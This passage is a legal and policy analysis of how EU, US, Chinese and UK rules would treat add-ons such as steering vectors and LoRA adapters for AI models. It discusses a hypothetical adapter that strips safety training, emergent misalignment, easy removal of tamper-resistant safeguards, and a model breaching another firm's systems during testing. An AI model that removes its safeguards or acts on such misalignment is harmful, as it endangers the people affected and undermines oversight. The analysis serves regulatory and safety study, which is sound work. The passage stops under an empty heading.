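File D tests how firm the one-third criterion is, because it greatly changes a model's behaviour with very little compute. The legal condition is a significant change, and compute is only a sign of one. The Commission justifies the criterion by saying it expects a large amount of compute to change a model significantly. That gives no reason to believe that a small amount cannot, and the experiments with rank-1 adapters show that it can. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, supports a flexible reading, describing one third as a general presumption and the degree of change as something still to be assessed case by case.

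Two other passages count against this reading. When the Commission set its compute criterion for general-purpose models, it added that a model below the threshold may exceptionally still qualify, but it added no such exception to the criterion for modifiers. The Commission also says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. Someone facing a fine over a 40 MB adapter would surely cite that answer in their defense.

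Even on a flexible reading, D must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk to make it a new model. D does not make the model more general, and if it only removes the model's reluctance, it hardly changes the model's capabilities. D could more plausibly change systemic risk, but only if the base model has systemic risk under the Act. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the base model in the example took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below 10^25. It therefore has no systemic risk in law unless the Commission has classified it that way on other grounds. The case would be much stronger for a version of D made for a model above 10^25.

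Treating D's maker as the provider of a model without systemic risk would also achieve little. The maker would have to write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of this would make D less dangerous, and a detailed summary of its data might help others reproduce it. Only the duties for models with systemic risk require anyone to assess and reduce the danger.

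Some makers could also rely on the research exclusion. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2(6) still exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption probably protects a laboratory that trains a misaligned adapter to study it. It is a weaker defence for someone who uploads the adapter to a public hub for any use.

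### Measuring the change in behaviour

Regulators could instead measure how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) sets out two ways to do this. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

The first method rates both models in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

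d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C₁ to C₄ are the original model's capability levels, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. If d exceeds a set value, the modified model counts as new. Because the differences add up, regulators could also track a series of modifications that push in the same direction, each too small to matter alone.

The second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions:

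κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A κ of 1 means the models always give the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. This method can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first because breadth defines a general-purpose model.

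The first method would probably miss file D. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests can still do everything it could before, so d could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to later work. The second method could detect D if the questions included dangerous requests. However, its creators designed it for multiple-choice tests, and nobody had tested the proposed extension to other formats.

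The study also lists steering from activations among the techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified, and LoRA among the methods of fine-tuning. The comparison would therefore apply to D's maker if D were an adapter but not if it were a steering vector, even though the two can have the same effect on the model's behavior.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a value for either threshold, because they consider that a policy choice. To reduce testing, they suggest looking for predictors of behavioural change that are easy to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount of data. For each common technique, researchers would vary these quantities, measure the effect on several models and check which quantities predict it. This might work for compression, where the main setting is the number of bits per weight. It looks less promising for adapters. As described earlier, the same training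 data can have very different effects at different layers, and neither compute nor the amount of data would predict the difference.

### Adding a scan of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second test based on risk. The modifier would also assess what the change could do to everyone it affects, using methods that engineers developed to anticipate failures. A modifier who found major new risks would become a provider, however little compute they had used.

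Under their test, fine-tuning on a manufacturer's carefully selected data would generally pass. Fine-tuning on hate speech would fail, as would training a model on news reports that led it to accuse a real person of a crime. They consider changes to a model's weights typically substantial if they disable its refusals, which would cover file D. Even a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, could be substantial if it told the model to produce hate speech. By the same reasoning, a steering vector could be too.

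This is a better test for D than compute or capability because it is based directly on risk. It is also less burdensome than the strictest option Hacker and Holweg consider, which would treat every fine-tune as substantial until thorough tests showed otherwise. They reject a pure compute rule partly because of emergent misalignment.

But a scan is a poor way to detect emergent misalignment. A careful person who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 would have expected it to write insecure code, not give advice on violence. Researchers found the risk by testing the finished model. The scan also relies on the modifier's honesty. A company would have reasons to do it properly, such as its reputation and possible liability for harm, but the maker of D already knows what the file is for and would gain nothing by writing it down.

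The legal basis is uncertain too. Hacker and Holweg derive their test by analogy from Article 25 of the Act, whose rule on modifications covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. They accept that only a court could settle the point. They wrote about the Commission's April 2025 draft, and the final guidelines contain no scan of consequences. "Major risk" is a vague standard for a duty that carries fines of millions of euros, so it would be better for legislators to add such a test than for courts to infer one.

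Hacker and Holweg also propose new legislation. Someone who makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate its risks before release, without taking on all the duties of a provider. Someone who makes a minor modification would only have to record a short internal analysis. These rules would suit D and E better than the present duties, which mostly concern documentation and copyright.

### Who would pay for the testing

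Both alternatives require more work than counting operations. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect measuring a change in behaviour "may be moderately burdensome". Hacker and Holweg want to divide the work between the original developer, who tests the base model, and the modifier, who repeats the same tests on the modified version. Any difference in the results shows what the modification did. They also propose a voluntary archive of original models so that the comparison can still be made later.

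Testing an adapter would take little computation compared with training it. If the 70-billion-parameter model answers 1,000 test questions at 500 tokens each, it performs about 7 × 10^16 operations, one sixtieth of what the example adapter took to train. The same test would take 50 times as much computation as making the example steering vector. Users can also change a vector's strength, so its maker would have to test it at several settings.

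Expertise costs more, because someone has to choose the questions, judge the answers and decide which differences matter. Hacker and Holweg admit that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms, and offer them a lighter version with a consequence scan, codes of conduct and standard templates. The firm behind file B could manage that, but the hobbyist behind file A would more likely skip the test or stop publishing.

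It would probably be cheapest for the original developers to publish their tests and the base model's results, since they need both for their own work. Hosts could then run a short automatic version of the tests on each upload and spread the cost over all their users. New adapters appear far too quickly to test by hand. This would also cover files like D, whose makers would never pay for a test themselves.

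### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as a user interface. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

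Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or who changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. As an example of the last case, Hacker and Holweg describe a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job candidates.

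This rule does not depend on compute, so even a small add-on can trigger it. For example, an employer might buy a tool for ranking job applicants and load an adapter trained on its own past hiring decisions. If the seller's assessment did not cover this change and the adapter makes the tool less accurate or less fair, the employer may become the provider and need a new assessment. The seller could avoid this by assessing certain add-ons in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, so the seller would have to limit its approval to specific files it had tested.

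The duty falls on whoever changes the system. A stranger who published the hiring adapter would not have changed any system, so Article 25 would normally apply to the employer who loaded it. This makes sense for an add-on with many harmless uses, because only the employer knows it will be used in a recruitment tool. It makes less sense when the add-on's maker hid a defect that the employer could not have found.

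The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment. Mayer Brown gives 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An add-on loaded in 2028 could therefore bring an older system under the rules if it counts as a significant change in design. This test is separate from the two for general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

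### Files A to E under each test

The table applies the Commission's guidelines, the two alternatives and Article 25 to the test files. It omits File F, which contains only text and a script, because neither counts as a model or a system under any of these rules.

| File | Provider under the 2025 guidelines? | New model by capability comparison? | Provider after a consequence scan? | Article 25, once it applies |
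|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steering vector for tone | No; its compute may count as zero | No; steering does not count as modifying the model | Probably not | Only for someone who uses it in a high-risk system |
| B: adapter for a firm's contracts | No | Probably not; the change is narrow | Probably not, unless the contracts contain risky personal data | Not for drafting contracts; yes if the firm uses the model to rank job applicants |
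| C: adapter for a real person's likeness | No | Probably not; the change is narrow | Probably, because of the harm to that person's rights | Not for ordinary image generation |
| D: adapter that weakens safety training | No, on the better reading | Probably not; capabilities stay much the same | Yes | Only for someone who loads it into a high-risk system |
| E: D merged into a full model | No, although E is clearly a model | Probably not, as for D | Yes | Only for someone who builds it into a high-risk system |

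File E doesn't raise the doubt about whether an add-on is a model, because it runs by itself and its maker has uploaded it to a hub. But merging adds almost nothing to its compute. Multiplying out the thin matrices for 80 layers takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, which a data-centre chip can perform in well under a second. E's maker might still count as a provider under a rule that Hacker and Holweg suggest by analogy with the rule on names in Article 25. Under their rule, a company that puts its own name or trademark on someone else's general-purpose model should become its provider. They acknowledge that a company could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT".

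## How frontier-model laws outside the EU define what they regulate

California and New York have passed laws on developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Neither law applies to an outsider who modifies such a model, because both cover only someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a single model. Under the EU guidelines, a modifier who uses enough compute can become a provider. The American rule that came closest to covering an adapter as a separate file was a January 2025 export control on any value a model had learned in training. It exempted almost everything made from open-weight models, and the federal government rescinded it in November 2026.

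### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The law's text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

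Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

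New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the legislature's amending bill repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word.

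The two laws differ mainly in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

One clause in New York's bill, looser than the rest, lets the state act against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" there without a disclosure statement on file. The bill doesn't define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the clause probably doesn't apply to someone running a modified copy.

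### Whose fine-tuning counts

Both laws count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Neither law specifies who "the developer" is when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. The phrase could mean whoever made the version in question, or only the company that did the original training.

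Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. If the fine-tuning counts, the result is a frontier model, because the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. But neither company is a frontier developer, because the first trained a model below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the required compute. Reading "used" to include the first company's compute is possible, but it strains the ordinary meaning of the word. Even a well-funded company could therefore fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, and a hobbyist using far less compute would be even less likely to meet it.

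The test files are much further from the threshold. Training their base model took about 1/16 of the threshold number of operations, and training the example adapter took about 1/24,000,000. If training the base model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, file E might itself be a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. E's maker would still not be a frontier developer, because someone else did that training.

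The rules differ when the original developer publishes the add-on, because both laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither law defines a substantial modification, but large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify one. A company could therefore choose a test based on compute, capability or risk, and its choice would determine whether its own version of file D needed a report. It is also debatable whether a separate 40 MB file is a "version" of a model.

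Both laws also treat the unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury. The drafters were probably thinking of intruders, but if an open-weight model's licence forbids removing safeguards, a modification that removes them is arguably unauthorised too. Even then, steering vectors and unmerged adapters don't change the original weights, so the wording fits E better than D. In any case, the original developer would have to report the incident.

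The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered one kind of derived model, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It had a separate category, with a threshold of $5 million in compute costs, for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York dropped the category when it adopted California's definitions. The category would not have covered ordinary add-ons, which cost far less, but it shows that legislators can write a second, lower threshold for models whose abilities come from someone else's training.

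### Federal pre-emption and future changes

President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Steptoe describes bills in Congress that would override state AI laws, although it thought them unlikely to pass at the time. No federal statute appears to have overridden either law by early December 2026.

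California may still change its definitions. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update them, taking into account any definition in federal law. But SB 53 gives this review the narrow aim of ensuring that the term "frontier developer" covers people who are themselves at the frontier of AI development, which leaves little scope for including makers of add-ons. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require another law.

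### Derivatives in SB 1047

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a term for modified models. The legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The bill, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to any "covered model derivative", which could be:

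- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

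Every item on the list is a copy of the model. An add-on shared by itself contains no copy, so neither D nor F would have been a derivative. The bill defined "post-training modification" broadly enough to include removing a model's safeguards, but that term describes something a person does to a model, and the maker of D has only written a file that others can use to do it. Each user who loaded D would create the derivative on their own machine.

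Whether a user's copy then counted as a derivative would have depended on the type of add-on. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to more data. Steering does not adjust the weights, so a copy running with file A would have been a derivative under the second item. Adapters are harder to classify. If training an adapter is fine-tuning, the third item would have applied only if the training cost more than $10 million, and an hour on one chip costs far less. The fourth item would have covered the copy only if an adapter counted as "other software".

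File E is harder still, because the adapter is no longer a separate file that could count as software. Read literally, the bill would have covered a model with a harmless steering vector for tone but not a merged model without safeguards. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court might have interpreted the bill to avoid this result. The drafters could have avoided the problem by removing the cost floor from the third item. To cover File D as well, they would have needed to add files made to modify a covered model.

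Under the bill, making a derivative did not in itself create duties. The developer of the covered model had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill's compute threshold therefore determined when responsibility passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier draft that set the cutoff for derivatives at 25% of a reference amount of compute, a fraction similar to the EU's one third.

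### The export control on learned values

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department took a different approach and regulated a model's parameters, the numbers inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The entry covered the parameters of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Exporters needed a licence for every country, with exceptions for certain recipients from 18 close partners and the United States. For most other destinations, the bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial.

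An adapter consists of values learned during training, so the definition could cover an adapter made for a closed model above the threshold, even without the model itself. It would also cover a trained steering vector, but not one made by averaging activations, which involves no training. There is a reasonable case for a narrower reading, because the rule treats "parameters" as another name for model weights and was meant to stop hostile governments and terrorists from obtaining whole models. An adapter is of little use to them without the closed model it was made for.

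For add-ons to open-weight models, the exemptions made this question irrelevant. The entry did not control parameters that someone had published, and a file on a public hub would normally qualify. It also exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded a limit. For an original model that took C operations, the limit was:

limit = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × C

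If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 5 × 10^25, about 12 million times the number used for the example adapter. The rule's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 rather than 2.5 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that users of open-weight models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes. It judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also acknowledged that access to weights makes safeguards easier to remove. But the exemption for small amounts of further training applied regardless of the training's purpose, so it would have protected D as much as B.

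Under a rule about synthetic data, if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single AI model, the exporter also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model was closed, the exporter had to add the compute used to train it as well. Suppose a firm trained a private adapter for an open-weight model entirely on text from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the 10% threshold applied to the adapter's training alone, the firm would have to add all 2 × 10^26 operations to its total and could lose the exemption. The more sensible reading is that the threshold applies to all the training behind the modified model, of which the adapter's share is negligible.

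Modifying closed weights abroad did not exempt them from US control. A note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) specifies that controlled foreign-made weights include those changed through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". This applied to weights trained abroad in facilities with certain advanced chips under US export control.

4E091 remained in the regulations much longer than most people thought. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, but it had never removed the text, according to a July 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary. A rule on remote access to advanced chips formally repealed 4E091 when it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms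 that this rule removed both 4E091 and the related control on foreign-made weights.

### Federal letters and voluntary reviews in 2026

The federal government still restricted access to some models after 4E091 ended. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq reports that the department relied on general export-control law and on rules about military and intelligence uses. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions later that month.

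These letters applied to one named company and two closed models, so they did not cover the six test files. The department could in principle send a similar letter to the maker of an add-on, but it would first have to identify that person, who may be anonymous or abroad. If the file were already public, the letter would also raise the problem of published material that led to the exemption in 4E091. A letter works best for a company that can switch off access, which nobody can do for an adapter on thousands of home computers.

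In August 2026, the White House also finalised a voluntary programme for reviewing AI models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the White House does not plan to publish the framework, which apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the programme excludes nearly all the base models for which outsiders can make add-ons.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against the exclusion. He points out that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered another company's systems during a security test, and that Meta plans to release the weights of a newer version. In his view, publishing a model's weights is no reason to skip the tests that a closed model would undergo. He also disputes the objection that review is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that fine-tuning can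 weaken safeguards in closed models too, and that developers should not leave safeguards out just because users can remove them.

His argument supports reviewing the base model, because many people will use it unmodified and its faults will affect them. The argument is less relevant to file D, because a model can pass every test with its safeguards in place and behave quite differently once someone loads an add-on. A review would help assess D only if the testers also examined weakened versions of the model.

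### China and the United Kingdom

China's general rules on generative AI regulate services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations and individuals who use the technology to offer content generation to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute was used or who trained the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model and offers it as a chatbot is therefore a provider, just like the original developer. Providers must use base models and training data from lawful sources, including when they fine-tune.

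The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a firm there that used file B internally would be exempt. They do not address a person who only uploads an add-on. A website that runs the add-on for visitors does offer a service. A Chinese case about adapters for the character Ultraman involved such a website and is discussed with the duties of hosts.

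The United Kingdom has no general AI statute that defines a model, a developer or a modification. It relies mostly on existing laws and regulators, so it has no general rule specifically for people who modify models. A specific criminal offence concerning image generators belongs with the law on unlawful tools.

### Files A to F under each instrument

The example base model is too small to meet the American thresholds, so they would exclude every file at the first step. The table therefore assumes that all six files relate to larger open-weight models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. "Excluded" means the wording rules out the file or its maker, and "silent" means the wording does not address the case.

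| Instrument | A, C and D: add-ons on public sites | B: add-on in private use | E: merged model | F: data and script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from 2027) | Excluded; the makers did not use 10^26 operations | Excluded, for the same reason | Excluded, although E may itself be a frontier model | Excluded, for the same reason |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Silent on the files; a copy running with A is a derivative, and one running with C or D may be | Silent on the file; the firm's running copy may be a derivative | Probably excluded by the $10 million floor | Silent |
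| Export entry 4E091 (rescinded) | Excluded; published | Excluded; made from published weights with little compute | Excluded; published | Excluded; contains no learned values |
| June 2026 export letters | Excluded, as far as is known; they named two closed models | Excluded, as for A | Excluded, as for A | Excluded, as for A |
| Federal review programme | Text unpublished; reportedly leaves out open-weight models | Same | Same | Same |
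| China's 2023 measures | Silent on uploading; reach anyone who runs the add-on as a public service in mainland China | Excluded while only the firm's staff use it | Silent on uploading; reach anyone who runs E as a public service there | Silent |
| UK general position | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

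## What the original developer must foresee

A rule can address add-ons without placing any duty on their makers, by requiring the original developer to consider, before releasing a model, what others could do to it. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI takes this approach by asking developers of the most advanced models to plan for the loss of those models' safeguards. A developer can easily foresee a file like D and take it into account when deciding whether to publish the weights. The approach does much less about file C, and the developer has little control over either file after release.

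### What the Code of Practice makes developers assume

Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its chairs assumed during drafting that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The 70-billion-parameter model in the test files was trained with too little compute to qualify, so suppose D was made for a larger open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

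The chapter mentions fine-tuning but not adapters or steering. It can still cover their effects because, for risk assessments, it defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including those with "limited or no safety" measures. The definition does not specify who made a version.

Developers must also treat the ease of removing a model's guardrails and the way they release the model as possible sources of risk. They must test the model at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and fine-tuning is one suggested technique. They must check whether the safeguards survive attacks, and leave a safety margin in case the safeguards fail or the model's capabilities improve later. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must not release the model.

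The developer partly controls how demanding this is, because it writes the scenarios that determine which attackers to consider. A scenario about a lone amateur requires much weaker tests than one about a well-funded laboratory.

The Code of Practice has no separate, stricter risk limit for open-weight models, but it requires safeguards that suit the way the developer distributes the model. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, watch for abuse and limit access to vetted users. These controls don't bind someone who runs the weights on their own hardware, so an honest assessment of an open release has to rely mainly on what the weights can do. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

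After release, developers must monitor the model. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and public forums, and recording breaches of the model's terms of use. These are examples, and developers do not have to examine every add-on for their models. They must also make it easy for downstream modifiers and others to report serious incidents, and give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

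The European Commission has begun to check this. In late August 2026, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Some of the questions concerned monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether they included developers of open-weight models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the present rules leave developers considerable discretion, that developers' biological risk tests are hard to compare, and that regulators can see little of how developers respond to new findings.

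### Which open-weight developers signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists several signatories that publish model weights: Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA are not listed either.

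Many add-ons are therefore for models whose developers have not signed. In Hugging Face's table of derived models, Alibaba and Meta together have more adapters than Google and Black Forest Labs. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under the Act if their models have systemic risk, but they must show compliance in some other way. A signature has little effect on safety if none of the company's models has systemic risk. The image model in the Commission's annex, for example, took only a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

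### Company safety frameworks

Many large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and how they will respond. These frameworks differ widely in how they treat changes that outsiders make to the developers' models.

The most detailed recent example for open weights comes from Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) started from an existing framework and looked for where it relied on the developer's control over a running model. They expect malicious users to remove safeguards and ordinary users to weaken them by accident while fine-tuning on harmless data. They also warn that one modified version can spread to many people. They therefore set a wider safety margin, so that an open-weight model triggers further evaluation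 at a lower level of capability than a closed model would.

Two of Tse and colleagues' judgments look doubtful for add-ons. They argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mostly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But someone who downloads D needs no skill in training a model, only the hardware to run it. They also leave out loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a model, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that outsiders can make a model broadly misbehave with a very small file. Although this is not loss of control, it seems a good reason to include that risk.

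OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. For an open release, OpenAI has applied this test to both the model it planned to publish and deliberately modified versions of it.

Meta and Mistral had done less in public by July 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Meta's safety framework did not commit it to publishing assessments of its models, and it published none for Llama 4. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. Input moderation does not address D, because anyone running the model can leave out the filter. Mistral has since been listed as a signatory to the Code, which would require a much fuller framework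 for any of its models with systemic risk.

A framework also binds only the company that adopts it. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts Anthropic, which flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible high risk for weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the two models may have differed in it, but no common standard required DeepSeek to assess its model for that risk.

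### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before 2025, developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk when anyone can modify the model. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded adversary could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the results.

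The researchers made modified versions that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The modified versions performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level in both areas. In biology, they did slightly better than o3 on one internal test and worse on the others. On outside biology tests, they did about as well as o3 on average. They were somewhat ahead of the open-weight models on some biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This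 conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights, though the company did not release the modified versions.

The researchers did not modify the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison was uneven. They acknowledge that it underestimates how dangerous the other models could become, so gpt-oss may have added even less risk than the figures suggest.

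Using existing models as a baseline is a more serious problem. If a release passes whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of passing releases can add up to a large increase in danger. The EU's AI Office is cautious about a related argument, that developers may change their safety approach in response to competitors' unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office told signatories in July 2026 to do this only in exceptional circumstances.

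The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calls this kind of test a crucial step for open-weight releases. The two 2026 tamper-resistance studies discussed below test defences against modification, rather than a company's model before release.

### Why a worst-case test can cover unknown add-ons

A developer can allow for file D without predicting it. Full fine-tuning could in principle produce the same weights as merging a LoRA adapter into the model. If testers could find the most dangerous possible setting of all the weights, no LoRA adapter could make the model more dangerous than that setting.

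Testers can find only the most dangerous setting that their data, budget and methods allow. Someone with better data or a later training method may find a more dangerous one. The same reasoning does not strictly apply to steering vectors, which do not change the weights, though their effects can be similar. The safety margin matters because a worst-case test gives only an informed estimate of the maximum risk.

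### How well models resist tampering

Developers would have less to foresee if they could build safeguards that outsiders cannot remove, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with very little data.

Newer research is not much more encouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts 15 defences into types and tests six. Its central point is that the developer fixes the defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary changes in the test conditions could overturn the original favourable results for two well-known defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents another defence and finds that it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Under the strongest attacks, two existing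 methods ended up with similar levels of harmful behaviour, which suggests that current defences share this limit. Both papers study changes to the weights, so neither shows how well a model would resist a steering vector.

Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more promising, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even when its refusals are gone. In research by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, this was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. When OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. This does not contradict the first result, because halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. Even after thorough filtering, an add-on can still supply some of the missing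 knowledge itself.

### The case for relying on the original developer

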